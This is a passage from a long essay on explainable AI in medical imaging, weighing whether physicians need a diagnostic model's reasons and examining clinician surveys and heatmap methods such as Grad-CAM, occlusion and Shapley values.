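Average accuracy still gives some guidance. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, the physician 80%, and their errors are independent. Then only the model is right in 18% of cases and only the physician in 8%, so when they disagree the model is right about 69% of the time. In practice, both tend to err on the same difficult images, which changes the figures. A physician who always deferred to the model would still be wrong in about 31% of disagreements. Good reasons could help the physician identify these cases. If the model's evidence for a fracture is a line that the physician recognises as the growth plate in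 a child's bone, the physician can overrule it with some confidence.

A physician can also check a model's diagnosis with a colleague's reading, another view or a CT scan. These may work better than an explanation, which gives evidence only about the model. A scan, for example, gives new evidence about the patient. The case for requiring reasons is strongest where another test would be slow, expensive or harmful.

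### Combining the result with what the model never saw

Physicians usually know things that the model does not, such as how the pain began or what a blood test showed. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that they cannot properly combine this knowledge with the output of a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Judges have to allow for the seriousness of the current charge themselves, because COMPAS ignores it, and many may not know that it does.

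In radiology a physician could easily make the opposite mistake and count age twice, which was the risk with the lumbar spine model. Suppose a model puts the chance of stenosis at 50%, and the patient's age would triple the odds. The physician should raise the estimate to 75% if the model ignored age, but leave it at 50% if the model had already inferred the patient's age from worn discs.

The argument seems sound, but it does not require an explanation of each case. The physician needs to know how much the model's output generally depends on age, and a developer can measure that once and put it in the instructions.

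### Justifying the decision

A physician who recommends surgery owes the patient an explanation. "The computer gave a probability of 0.87" hardly seems to be one, so the physician seems to need the model's reasons.

This step confuses explanation with justification. Hatherley and colleagues cite Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, three critics of current explanation methods, for the distinction. An explanation shows how the model reached its answer, while a justification shows why the answer should be believed. "The model relied on the side marker" could explain an answer perfectly without justifying it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that the focus on explanation has led researchers to neglect justification.

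A track record can also justify a decision. Doctors act on blood tests because the tests are reliable, though few could describe the chemistry. Similarly, a physician could tell a patient that a model finds 93 of 100 cases but raises many false alarms, so an MRI scan should come next. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining explanations with information about who built the model, what data they used and where it is known to fail.

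A general success rate may not satisfy the patient. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025), a statement by 18 experts, warns that patients may be unhappy with an explanation that does not fit their own experience of the illness. A general success rate has even less to do with that experience.

### The argument from medical practice

Opponents of requiring explanations point out that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Medicine accepts such drugs once there is good evidence of benefit, and opponents argue that it should accept a diagnostic model with proven accuracy on the same basis. Preferring a less accurate model because it comes with reasons would mean more missed diseases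 and more needless tests.

Doctors have also been wrong when they had good reasons. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, but trials showed otherwise. In another trial, beta-carotene supplements were supposed to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but those who took them developed more cancer than the comparison group. Doctors' own judgements are not transparent either, since a radiologist may sense that a shadow looks wrong and find the words for it afterwards.

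People who argue against requiring explanations still want developers to test each model for a particular task, compare it with existing care in prospective trials, and keep checking it in use. With some products, patients' safety has to rest on this testing. Starke and colleagues describe software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and sends only the others to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 images from Finland, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. No physician looks at the images it clears, so no one would read an explanation.

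The comparison with drugs is weaker in one respect, because a tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, while an X-ray model's output can change with the machine and the way staff position patients. A good result at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will perform at the next, as when the pneumonia model performed worse in Indiana. Supporters of validation can accept this and ask for tests at each new site.

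DeGrave and colleagues raise the harder problem that some shortcuts also work at the new site. They found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at hospitals outside the training data. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both places, a model could do well in both partly by recognising men. They conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Validation that measured accuracy separately for men and women would also expose this shortcut, but only if someone suspected it. Explanation methods can give people a reason to suspect a shortcut, and an experiment can then test for it, as happened with the side markers.

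### Explanations that reassure falsely

Someone who wants reasons in principle can still object to the ones now available. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, which summarises an article by Babic and colleagues in *Science*, a post hoc method finds a simple function that approximates the black box, but the black box still makes the decisions. The physician therefore acts on the black box's output after reading reasons that come from the approximation. Babic and colleagues call the resulting understanding "ersatz". If such reasons look convincing even when the model is wrong, they could make a physician less careful. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam therefore prioritise thorough validation over explanations of single cases.

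Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without exactly matching the model's reasoning. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not be their real ones. They also cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. To limit over-reliance, software could make physicians record their own judgement before it shows the model's.

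The comparison with colleagues is only partly convincing. A physician can ask a colleague follow-up questions, and learns over years of working together when to trust the answers. People also give flawed reasons, but that doesn't justify adding another source of them. The argument that explanations are useful is better, but it depends on whether these explanations help physicians with X-rays.

### Interpretable models and the price in accuracy

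Rudin also distrusts post hoc explanations but concludes instead that developers should use models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong a tenth of the time, the user cannot tell when. Heatmaps also show which part of an image a network uses but not how the network uses it. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog.

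"Wrong" is too strong a word for some explanations, since a summary can leave things out without misstating them. But summaries are still a problem for a physician who cannot tell a good one from a bad one.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Neither rule would require patients to accept a worse diagnosis, so both avoid the main objection from medical practice. The first rule would change little if interpretable models for X-rays were always less accurate than black boxes.

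Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth". The best evidence for this comes from data in which each entry already means something. Three rules based on age, sex and past offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and interpreting the results helped the team correct the data. A single pixel in an X-ray means almost nothing, and for images Rudin claims only that developers can build "some forms of interpretability" into a network without losing accuracy. These may not be the forms physicians need.

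### What experiments can settle

Most of this dispute is about facts. Researchers can give physicians the same cases with and without the model's reasons, and count how often the physicians catch its errors and how often they overrule it when it is right. Researchers should also measure any accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, and compare that loss with the benefit of the reasons. Suppose a black box detects 900 of 1,000 cancers and an interpretable model detects 880. On accuracy alone, a hospital should prefer the interpretable model only if its reasons help physicians find more than 20 cancers they would otherwise have missed, without too many extra false alarms.

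The argument about justification is different because a physician might owe a patient facing surgery an answer about that patient's own body even if reasons never changed a diagnosis. Accuracy figures cannot show whether physicians have this duty. Experiments also cannot determine who should carry the burden of proof before their results are in. Two hospitals could agree on every published number and differ only in which mistake they would rather risk, so one may use an accurate black box until someone shows harm, while the other refuses it until someone shows that physicians can supervise it.

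## What clinicians say they need from an explanation

To choose which explanations to build and test, researchers have asked clinicians what they want in surveys, interviews and design sessions. Clinicians agree fairly well on what they would use an explanation for. Their answers are much weaker evidence that any particular explanation would improve their decisions, because people can like an explanation, or feel they understand it, without using it well.

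### Radiologists and the doctors who send them patients

In *CheXplain*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe how they designed an interface for explaining chest X-ray findings. They first surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who send patients for imaging and receive the radiologist's report. Both groups answered matching questions about how radiologists explain their reports. The referring physicians also answered questions about an imaginary "AI radiologist", a program that lists the findings in an image.

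Of the 39 referring physicians, 38 said they were likely to trust a human radiologist, but only about a third expressed trust in the program. They said they asked human radiologists for an explanation mainly when the report had not answered their question, or when a finding was unusual or critical. They would want one from the program mostly when they thought it was wrong or were unsure whether they or the program was right. This fits the argument that reasons help settle disagreements. However, few doctors had used such software in 2020, so the answers describe expectations rather than experience.

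A lung specialist, a radiologist and an allergist then helped the team design mock-ups. Three paediatricians, an internist and two medical students tried the finished interface.

Xie and colleagues concluded that radiologists and referring physicians need different kinds of reasons. Radiologists want to see how the software got from the image to the finding, for example which region it examined. Referring physicians care more about what the team calls justification, meaning evidence from outside the image, such as an earlier X-ray, a CT scan or how common the disease is. The design sessions also suggested that doctors who knew more radiology tended to start from details in the image and work up to a diagnosis, while those who knew less tended to start from the diagnosis and work down to the details.

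The contrast is plausible, since a marked region is of limited use to a doctor who cannot judge what is in it, but there is little evidence for it. The survey did not ask radiologists about AI, only one radiologist took part in the design sessions, and none tested the finished interface. The referring physicians also asked for marks on the image, a request we would expect mainly from radiologists if the contrast held.

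### Emergency physicians and radiographers

Emergency physicians often act on an X-ray before a radiologist has reported it, so their needs may fall between those of the other two groups. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* covers acute care staff, though not X-rays specifically. One emergency physician interviewed for the paper accepted the idea of a black box but said that it "needs to at least make logical sense". A nurse practitioner wanted to be able to override the software's recommendation.

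In the survey for the same study, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. These statements are about different things, and the same person could agree with both, so the gap between the figures does not support the paper's interpretation that trust depends on transparency.

An experiment by Gaube and colleagues hints that clinicians in different roles differ in how much explanations help them, as well as in their opinions about explanations. Marks on X-rays improved the accuracy of 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians, but made no significant difference for 106 radiologists. The marks did not noticeably change either group's confidence in their diagnoses. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) summarise the experiment in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease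 Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a review of ten studies.

The main evidence on radiographers is a British survey of 86 who write reports on X-rays as well as taking them. Rosenbacke and colleagues count it among the studies in which explanations increased trust, but they list no explanation that the radiographers tried out, so the survey seems to record what radiographers believe would affect their trust. In *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025) list explainability and interpretability among the main factors in the same survey. Neither review describes a need specific to radiographers. One might expect them to care about positioning, since they take the images and could repeat a bad one.

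### Checking a location

The referring physicians in the CheXplain survey wanted the software to mark the area of concern instead of describing it vaguely. Several people who later tried the interface also valued seeing where to look. When the software marks an area instead of only making a claim about the whole image, a doctor can check the claim by examining that area.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) reports a similar wish in a long-running study of a model that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers first gave clinicians predictions without explanations, to find out what they would ask. The clinicians wanted to compare the model's assessment with their own, rather than get the technical account of its inner workings that the developers had expected them to want. The developers then proposed marking the stretches of video that carried a higher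 risk, so that clinicians could rewatch them and decide whether they agreed. One clinician said that she would be accountable for the final decision, and that this form of explanation let her evaluate the system against her own expertise.

The makers of a commercial chest X-ray tool came to much the same view. While designing the display for a model that reports 124 findings, they interviewed radiologists and other clinicians in rounds, with four to seven radiologists in each. The doctors they quote liked a coloured map of each finding's location because they could compare it with the unmarked image. In one of the company's examples, the map helped a clinician judge a flagged rib fracture, which turned out to be old. The company chose which comments about its own product to publish, so the comments show that some doctors liked the map but not how many.

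A doctor who uses a mark in this way is checking the patient's image more than the model. If there is clearly a fracture under the mark, the diagnosis is probably right whatever the network relied on. A map that accurately outlines the fracture could therefore meet this need without being faithful to the model. It would not help anyone discover shortcuts, a need the interviewed clinicians rarely seem to have had in mind.

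### Comparing with earlier and similar cases

Both groups in the CheXplain survey reported that radiologists most often explain a finding by comparing the image with the patient's earlier X-rays or with another kind of scan. All three doctors in the design sessions wanted software to offer these comparisons. The radiologist would check whether a finding was already there and whether it was getting better or worse, and the allergist thought new findings should come first. The team built a side-by-side display with a filter that shows only what has changed.

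The interface also showed X-rays of other patients with the same finding, and pairs of normal and abnormal examples of a chosen region. The six testers rated these image comparisons as the most helpful group of features. One paediatrician warned that a finding can look very different in different patients, so a doctor may search the examples for a common feature that does not exist.

More seriously, the comparisons misled testers about what the software had analysed. Before using the interface, five of the six testers could not say how the software had reached its result. Afterwards, all six said that it had compared the image with normal and abnormal images and with the patient's earlier ones. Xie and colleagues treat this as improved understanding, but the network took only one image as input. The interface showed the other images beside the result to help the doctors. Xie and colleagues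 do note that two testers wrongly thought the software had analysed the earlier X-rays, and they recommend that designers show clearly what the model received.

### Knowing how sure the model is and what else it could be

The radiologist in the CheXplain design sessions wanted more than a percentage, asking why the software was only 90% sure and to see "the gap between 90% and 100%". The team responded with a row of X-rays with the same finding, sorted by the model's probability. A doctor can see, for example, that images scored at 80% for fluid in the lungs look much like those scored near 100%. The lung specialist suggested giving the disease's frequency in the population as a baseline.

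The commercial team displayed confidence as a bar showing how far the score lies from the cut-off for reporting a finding and how uncertain the score is. An emergency doctor liked it because seeing the uncertainty left room to disagree with the software. This use is reasonable if the stated confidence matches how often the model is right, which an interview about the bar's design cannot establish.

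Clinicians also want to know about other possible diagnoses. In the CheXplain survey, 18 participants named a fuller list of candidate diagnoses as a way of explaining an X-ray. A radiologist interviewed by the commercial team said a list of five might include a reasonable diagnosis that a human would not have thought of.

A list of possible diagnoses doesn't show why the model ranked one above another. The paired examples in CheXplain come closer, because a doctor can compare the patient's heart with an enlarged one and a normal one. But the doctor still has to rule out diagnoses, and the model may have used some other difference between the images.

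### Knowing where the model was trained and where it fails

Mingels (2026) says clinicians need clearer information about training data and performance, and recommends presenting it in layers that fit into clinical work. A doctor could then see a short summary first and open the details when needed. In a Swedish study of clinical radiology, Mertz and colleagues list transparency, reliability and quality checks as the main factors for trust. These needs mostly concern the model as a whole rather than individual diagnoses.

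The radiologist in the CheXplain design sessions asked more specifically for the factors the software had considered, such as the patient's age and smoking history. Doctors need to know this to avoid counting age twice, the problem that arose with the lumbar spine model. CheXplain's network received neither fact, although it might have picked up signs of age from the image. The team instead built a display that combined how common a disease is with the findings that made it more or less likely. Most of the testers liked the idea but found it too ambitious and worried that it left out other important factors.

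More information about performance may not make doctors feel better informed. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants rated their understanding at 4.68 on average when the software showed its performance figures, and at 5.20 for the Centor score, a short standard checklist for strep throat. Familiarity with the checklist may explain part of the difference, since ratings did not differ significantly between the ways of explaining the AI's advice. The explainable software still improved accuracy.

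### Linking findings across views

These studies provide very little direct evidence on how clinicians want a model to link findings across several X-ray views. CheXplain's network read one image at a time, and the comparisons clinicians asked for were with earlier images, other kinds of scan and other patients. The cerebral palsy study used video, and the strep throat study did not involve X-rays. None of them shows whether a radiologist would prefer a line joining the same lesion in two mammograms, a separate heatmap on each, or a statement that the lesion is hidden in one view.

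Doctors who want a filter for what has changed between two dates might also want one for what moved between flexion and extension, so that filter may be worth trying. Xie and colleagues warn against giving doctors a separate explanation system for each type of data, because the doctors must then work out how the software handled the case as a whole. The lumbar spine model raises the same problem, because it gives physicians three heatmaps, one for each pose, and they must work out how the model handled the poses together.

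Multi-view software could lead doctors to make a mistake similar to the one the testers made about earlier X-rays. If a screen shows a frontal and a lateral image beside one diagnosis, a doctor will naturally assume that the model used both, even if it used only one. The display should at least show which views the model received.

### Which format radiologists prefer

Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, tested several explanation formats with radiologists on a realistic task. The study used PET-CT, which combines a CT scan with an image of how actively tissues take up a radioactive sugar, rather than X-ray views. Ten radiologists from eight British institutions judged how far lung cancers had spread. Each assessed three cases, first alone, then with the AI's recommendation, and finally with an explanation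 as well. The explanation was a heatmap in one case, a plot of features that the model had supposedly learned in another, and a decision tree of its rules in the third.

Six of the nine radiologists who gave usable rankings put heatmaps first. They found heatmaps easy to use and similar to how they routinely search for lesions, but too shallow to explain why the AI had chosen a particular stage. Decision trees did explain this, but required more effort. Many participants wanted to choose the depth of explanation based on the difficulty of the case.

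Clinicians liked heatmaps best but rated them less useful than the other two formats. On a five-point scale, the median usefulness rating was 3.5 for heatmaps and 4.0 for each of the others. All three ratings were significantly higher than 1, but 1 was the lowest possible score, so no answer could have counted against an explanation. The result shows only that nearly everyone found some use in each format.

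Only one of about 30 staging decisions changed after an explanation. The explanations may have had little influence, or most decisions may have needed no change. The feature plots showed a crude rule in the AI's supposed reasoning, and in their comments participants often blamed the explanation for it instead of the AI. Asking users which explanation they like could therefore favour one that hides a model's faults.

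The AI in this study was simulated. Its recommendations and explanations came from a consultant radiologist's reports, and the team altered one recommendation for each participant. Simulating the AI kept technical errors in the explanations from distorting the comparison, but heatmaps from a real model might be less popular. All ten participants are also among the paper's authors, and another author works for Mirada Medical, the company whose software displayed the scans.

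### Trust and the feeling of understanding

Larger surveys mostly find that clinicians welcome explanations. In their review, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that among 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use it. They also describe a study of pathology images in which about 70% of participants said that explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* and report that a survey of 97 clinicians found high ratings for heatmaps on chest X-rays.

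Clinicians still report some caution about AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology*, a 2025 Swiss survey, found that 80% of respondents agreed that AI could support diagnosis, but only 12.1% trusted it as much as they trusted their colleagues. 87.9% said they critically reviewed its outputs, though observation would be needed to confirm that they do so as carefully as they say.

Explanations can also raise trust without any improvement in the model. *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* describes 30 optometrists who saw AI diagnoses of eye scans with and without coloured overlays outlining parts of the image. They trusted the AI significantly more with the overlays, although its accuracy was the same. The extra trust would be justified if the overlays helped them tell right diagnoses from wrong ones, but trust ratings don't measure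 that.

Asking clinicians whether an explanation is clear can also overestimate how well they understand it. Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the machine*, interviewed 27 clinicians (10 ophthalmic specialists, 10 ophthalmic practitioners and 7 oncologists) about AI analyses of retinal scans. According to Ud Din and colleagues, these clinicians often thought they understood the outputs better than they did, and their comprehension varied among the six types of output.

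In this study, explanations increased trust when the AI's output matched expert opinion. When a case was complex and the AI was wrong, experienced clinicians trusted it less after seeing an explanation, but less experienced clinicians had mixed reactions. This is a problem for software intended to help doctors with little training in a specialty, because the doctors who would gain the most from its advice may be the least able to judge the reasons for it.

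People can find an explanation clearer in one format than in another without understanding it measurably better. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compares two methods that score how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. In two experiments, participants felt that they understood one method, presented as text, better than the other, presented as a chart. The average ratings in the first experiment were 6.55 and 5.62. But participants given the first method were no better at recognising the correct definition of what the explanation showed, though the experiments could have missed a modest difference. In the first experiment, participants also found the same method easier to understand as text than as a chart, so at least some of the feeling of clarity came from the presentation.

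## How heatmaps and boxes are made, and whether they reflect the model

Whether a heatmap reflects what the model used depends on how the software computes it. Researchers can test this on the model without involving clinicians, whose opinions of the heatmap cannot answer the question.

### Grad-CAM step by step

The lumbar spine heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which starts from the features that an encoder produces just before the classifier. These features form a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one pattern appears in the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It turns an X-ray 320 pixels wide into 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 cells.

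Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of grid $k$ in cell $(i,j)$, $N$ the number of cells in a grid, and $z_c$ the model's score for diagnosis $c$ before it becomes a probability. The software then does the following:

1. It calculates how much the score would change with a tiny increase in each cell. This is the gradient, $\partial z_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$.
2. It averages the gradients within each grid to get one weight per grid:
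$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$
3. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces negative values with zero:
$$L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$
4. It enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Take an invented model with two grids of four cells. One grid responds to a hazy edge and the other to clear lung. The model averages each grid, doubles the first average and subtracts the second. Both averages are 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1. A small increase in any cell of the first grid raises the score by 2/4 = 0.5 times as much, and the same increase in the second grid lowers it by 0.25 times as much. The weights are therefore 0.5 and −0.25:

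$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Before the negative values are removed, the four cells add up to 1, which is the score. In any network that averages its grids and then applies a single linear layer, the cells add up to the score, apart from a constant. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map is not independent evidence about the decision, because it only spreads the score over the image. A confident false alarm also has a high score, so it produces a bright patch somewhere.

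Removing the negative values hides the evidence against the diagnosis. In the example, the lower half of the image reduced the score by 1, but the heatmap leaves that half blank, as if it had no effect.

In other networks, Grad-CAM can mark places that did not affect the score. Suppose a grid has the value 3 in two cells, but only the left cell affects the score, so the gradients are 2 and 0. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by the average gradient, 1, and so marks them equally. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 6 and 0. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that HiResCAM reflects the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, and that Grad-CAM lacks this guarantee. In the paper's experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM often marked larger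 and rounder areas than HiResCAM did.

The difference affects some multi-view models. If a model averages each view's grid before fusing the views, every cell in a grid has the same gradient and the two methods agree. If patches of one view attend to patches of the other, the gradients can vary from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM may mark tissue that had no influence on the model's output.

### Covering part of the image

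Occlusion tests the model by changing its input. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, divided each chest X-ray into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. They covered each of the 256 patches in turn with grey, reran the model each time, and recorded how far its preference for its answer fell. If covering a patch lowered a model's score from 0.80 to 0.50, the map would show 0.30 there.

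Covering patches of an image and rerunning the model gives more direct evidence of what the model relies on than a gradient does, but it takes 256 extra runs per image and the result depends on what covers the patch. A grey square is unlike anything in a normal X-ray, so the model may react to the square as well as to the loss of tissue. In one test, Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the region that a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with hiding a random region of the same size. The difference was 0.568 when they used grey and 0.692 when they used blurring. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, reports that the results of such tests also depend on the size of the patches and on whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

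Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears in both views. If a tumour shows clearly in the frontal and lateral views, covering it in only one may leave the probability unchanged, so the map would not highlight it in either. To detect its effect, the software would have to cover the tumour in both views at once. With 256 patches per view, trying every pair takes 65,536 runs. If the two views line up, the software can pair each frontal patch with only the 16 lateral patches at the same height, which reduces this to 4,096.

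### Boxes from a detector

Developers train a detector on images in which radiologists have drawn boxes around the disease. The network learns to predict each box's position and a score for it, and misplaced boxes count as errors during training. A classifier is usually trained only to predict whether the disease is present, so the locations in its heatmap are a by-product of that training.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues compared eight heatmap methods with networks trained to locate disease (*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, 2020). They scored each map on how well it ranked pixels inside the radiologists' marks above those outside, with 1 being perfect. For pneumonia, the best heatmap method scored 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a detector trained on boxes. For pneumothorax, the best heatmap method scored 0.224, compared with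 0.404 for a network trained on outlines. When the purpose is to locate disease, they recommend networks trained to do so.

A detector's box is a second prediction about the patient and may be unrelated to the diagnosis shown beside it. If a separate classifier makes the diagnosis, the box can correctly surround a fracture even though the classifier relied on a side marker. The box and the diagnosis are more closely linked when the software derives the diagnosis from the boxes, for instance by using the highest box score as the patient's probability of fracture. Even then, tissue outside the box may have influenced its score.

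Software can also turn a heatmap into a box, commonly by keeping the cells above half of the map's range and drawing a rectangle around the largest connected piece. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) applied this rule to class activation maps, which are like Grad-CAM but keep the negative values. The typical box had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's box.

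Raising the cut-off to three quarters of the range reduced this to about 1.5 times. Qiu measured agreement as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With the higher cut-off, the share of boxes overlapping by at least 0.1 rose from 52.7% to 58.6%, but the share overlapping by at least 0.5 fell from 14.1% to 5.9%. The model and its maps did not change, so a published overlap figure means little without the rule for drawing the boxes.

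### Comparing heatmaps across views

To colour a heatmap, software usually rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. With several views, it can scale each map by its own peak or all of them by the highest peak in the set. The choice can change which views seem important:

| View | Highest raw value | Scaled separately | Scaled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Lateral | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
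| Oblique | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |

If each view's heatmap is scaled to its own range, every view has an equally bright spot, and a physician could reasonably conclude that all the views supported the diagnosis equally. *KANEx* (Shailya, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) scales its heatmaps this way, which is harmless for comparing places within one image but would remove the differences between views in a multi-view display. Park and colleagues scaled their three lumbar spine maps jointly to avoid this.

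Joint scaling works only if the raw values are in the same unit. Grad-CAM values meet this condition if they all come from the combined model's score, because each is a feature multiplied by its effect on that score. If one encoder's features are ten times larger than another's but the classifier's weights for them are ten times smaller, the products are the same. Heatmaps from separately trained single-view models refer to different scores, so dividing them all by one number does not make them comparable.

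The peak can also mislead when one view has a small bright spot and another has a large, fainter patch. Suppose the frontal map has one cell with a value of 8 and the lateral map has ten cells with a value of 2. The frontal view looks four times as important by its peak, but its total is 8 and the lateral view's is 20. Printing the total beside each map would help, especially if it included the negative values.

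Neither kind of scaling makes heatmaps comparable between patients. The brightest spot gets the value 1 whether the model gave a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, so a physician cannot judge the model's confidence from how vivid the colours are.

### Dividing the credit between two views

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among the players, can give each view a single number. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.10 with neither view, 0.40 with the frontal view alone, 0.30 with the lateral alone and 0.80 with both. Adding the frontal view first raises the probability by 0.30. Adding it after the lateral raises it by 0.50. The Shapley value is the average over the two orders:

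$$\phi_{\text{frontal}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.40-0.10)+(0.80-0.30)\big]=0.40$$

$$\phi_{\text{lateral}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.30-0.10)+(0.80-0.40)\big]=0.30$$

The two values add up to 0.70, which is the full rise in probability from 0.10 to 0.80. With three views, the calculation would need the probabilities for all eight combinations of views, and it would average each view's contribution over the six orders in which the views can be added.

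On their own, the views raise the probability by 0.30 and 0.20. The other 0.20 appears only when the model has both. This is the interaction, 0.80 − 0.40 − 0.30 + 0.10, and the Shapley rule gives half of it to each view. A physician who sees only 0.40 and 0.30 cannot tell that any of the credit depended on the combination. In the three invented models below, the views work together in completely different ways but the split is the same:

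| How the views contribute | Neither | Frontal only | Lateral only | Both | Shapley value of each view | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own evidence | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Only the pair is informative | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Either view is enough | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.70 |

If the lateral image is badly positioned, a physician could largely ignore the problem when either view alone is enough, but should discard the diagnosis when the views are informative only together. A vertebra that slips between flexion and extension is close to the second case, since neither image alone shows the movement. Software that reports Shapley values for views should therefore also report the interaction between views.

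The split also depends on what replaces a missing view. Suppose the probability of 0.40 for the frontal view alone was computed with a blank lateral image. With a healthy person's lateral image instead, it might be only 0.20, because a clear lateral view is evidence against the disease. If the other three probabilities stay the same, the frontal view is now credited with 0.30 and the lateral with 0.40, which reverses their order even though the model and the patient are the same.

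The choice of replacement image affects what is measured. Using a blank image combines the effect of losing information with the effect of the model handling blanks poorly, the problem described earlier for missing views. Using a healthy image measures how far the patient's view differs from a normal one. Averaging the results over lateral images from many patients measures how far the patient's view differs from a typical one, but this pairs images of different bodies, which the model may never have seen in training.

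### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, erasing what the network learned should change the map. Arun and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and measured how much each method's maps still resembled the originals. A method passed if this resemblance fell below the resemblance between maps of randomly paired images. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two failed on pneumonia.

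Grad-CAM passed on both, but XRAI, the heatmap method that had best matched the radiologists' marks, failed on both. A map like XRAI's may follow the visible edges of the anatomy and look sensible whatever the network has learned.

Chapagai and colleagues ran a similar test on Grad-CAM in 2026. When they randomised only the final layer, the correlation between the new maps and the originals was 0.03 for their convolutional network and −0.13 for their transformer. Both models therefore passed, but the same heatmaps barely helped to identify wrong decisions. The test can rule out maps that don't depend on the model, but it cannot show that a map marks the right places.

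Arun and colleagues also trained the same network twice from different random starting points and compared the maps on a scale where identical maps score 1. For pneumothorax, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the method, while the outputs of two networks trained on outlines scored 0.98. For pneumonia, the XRAI method scored 0.84, slightly above the detector's 0.80.

Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of an image, so a method with low repeatability may still be faithful. Low repeatability is still awkward for physicians, because a software update could change the explanation shown for a diagnosis without changing the diagnosis.

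Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same model, and a physician who sees only one map would not know it. Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for parts of an image, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the image. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed on which decisions had maps concentrated on the chest, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlations with either were only 0.06 to 0.45. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well, and Grad-CAM differed from both.

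### Overlap with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others marked the same findings separately as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best heatmap method, but its heatmaps overlapped with the reference outlines about a quarter less, on average, than the benchmark radiologists' outlines did. Its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the benchmark radiologists' points did.

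The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76.2% lower than the radiologists'. For consolidation and atelectasis, however, its overlap was higher.

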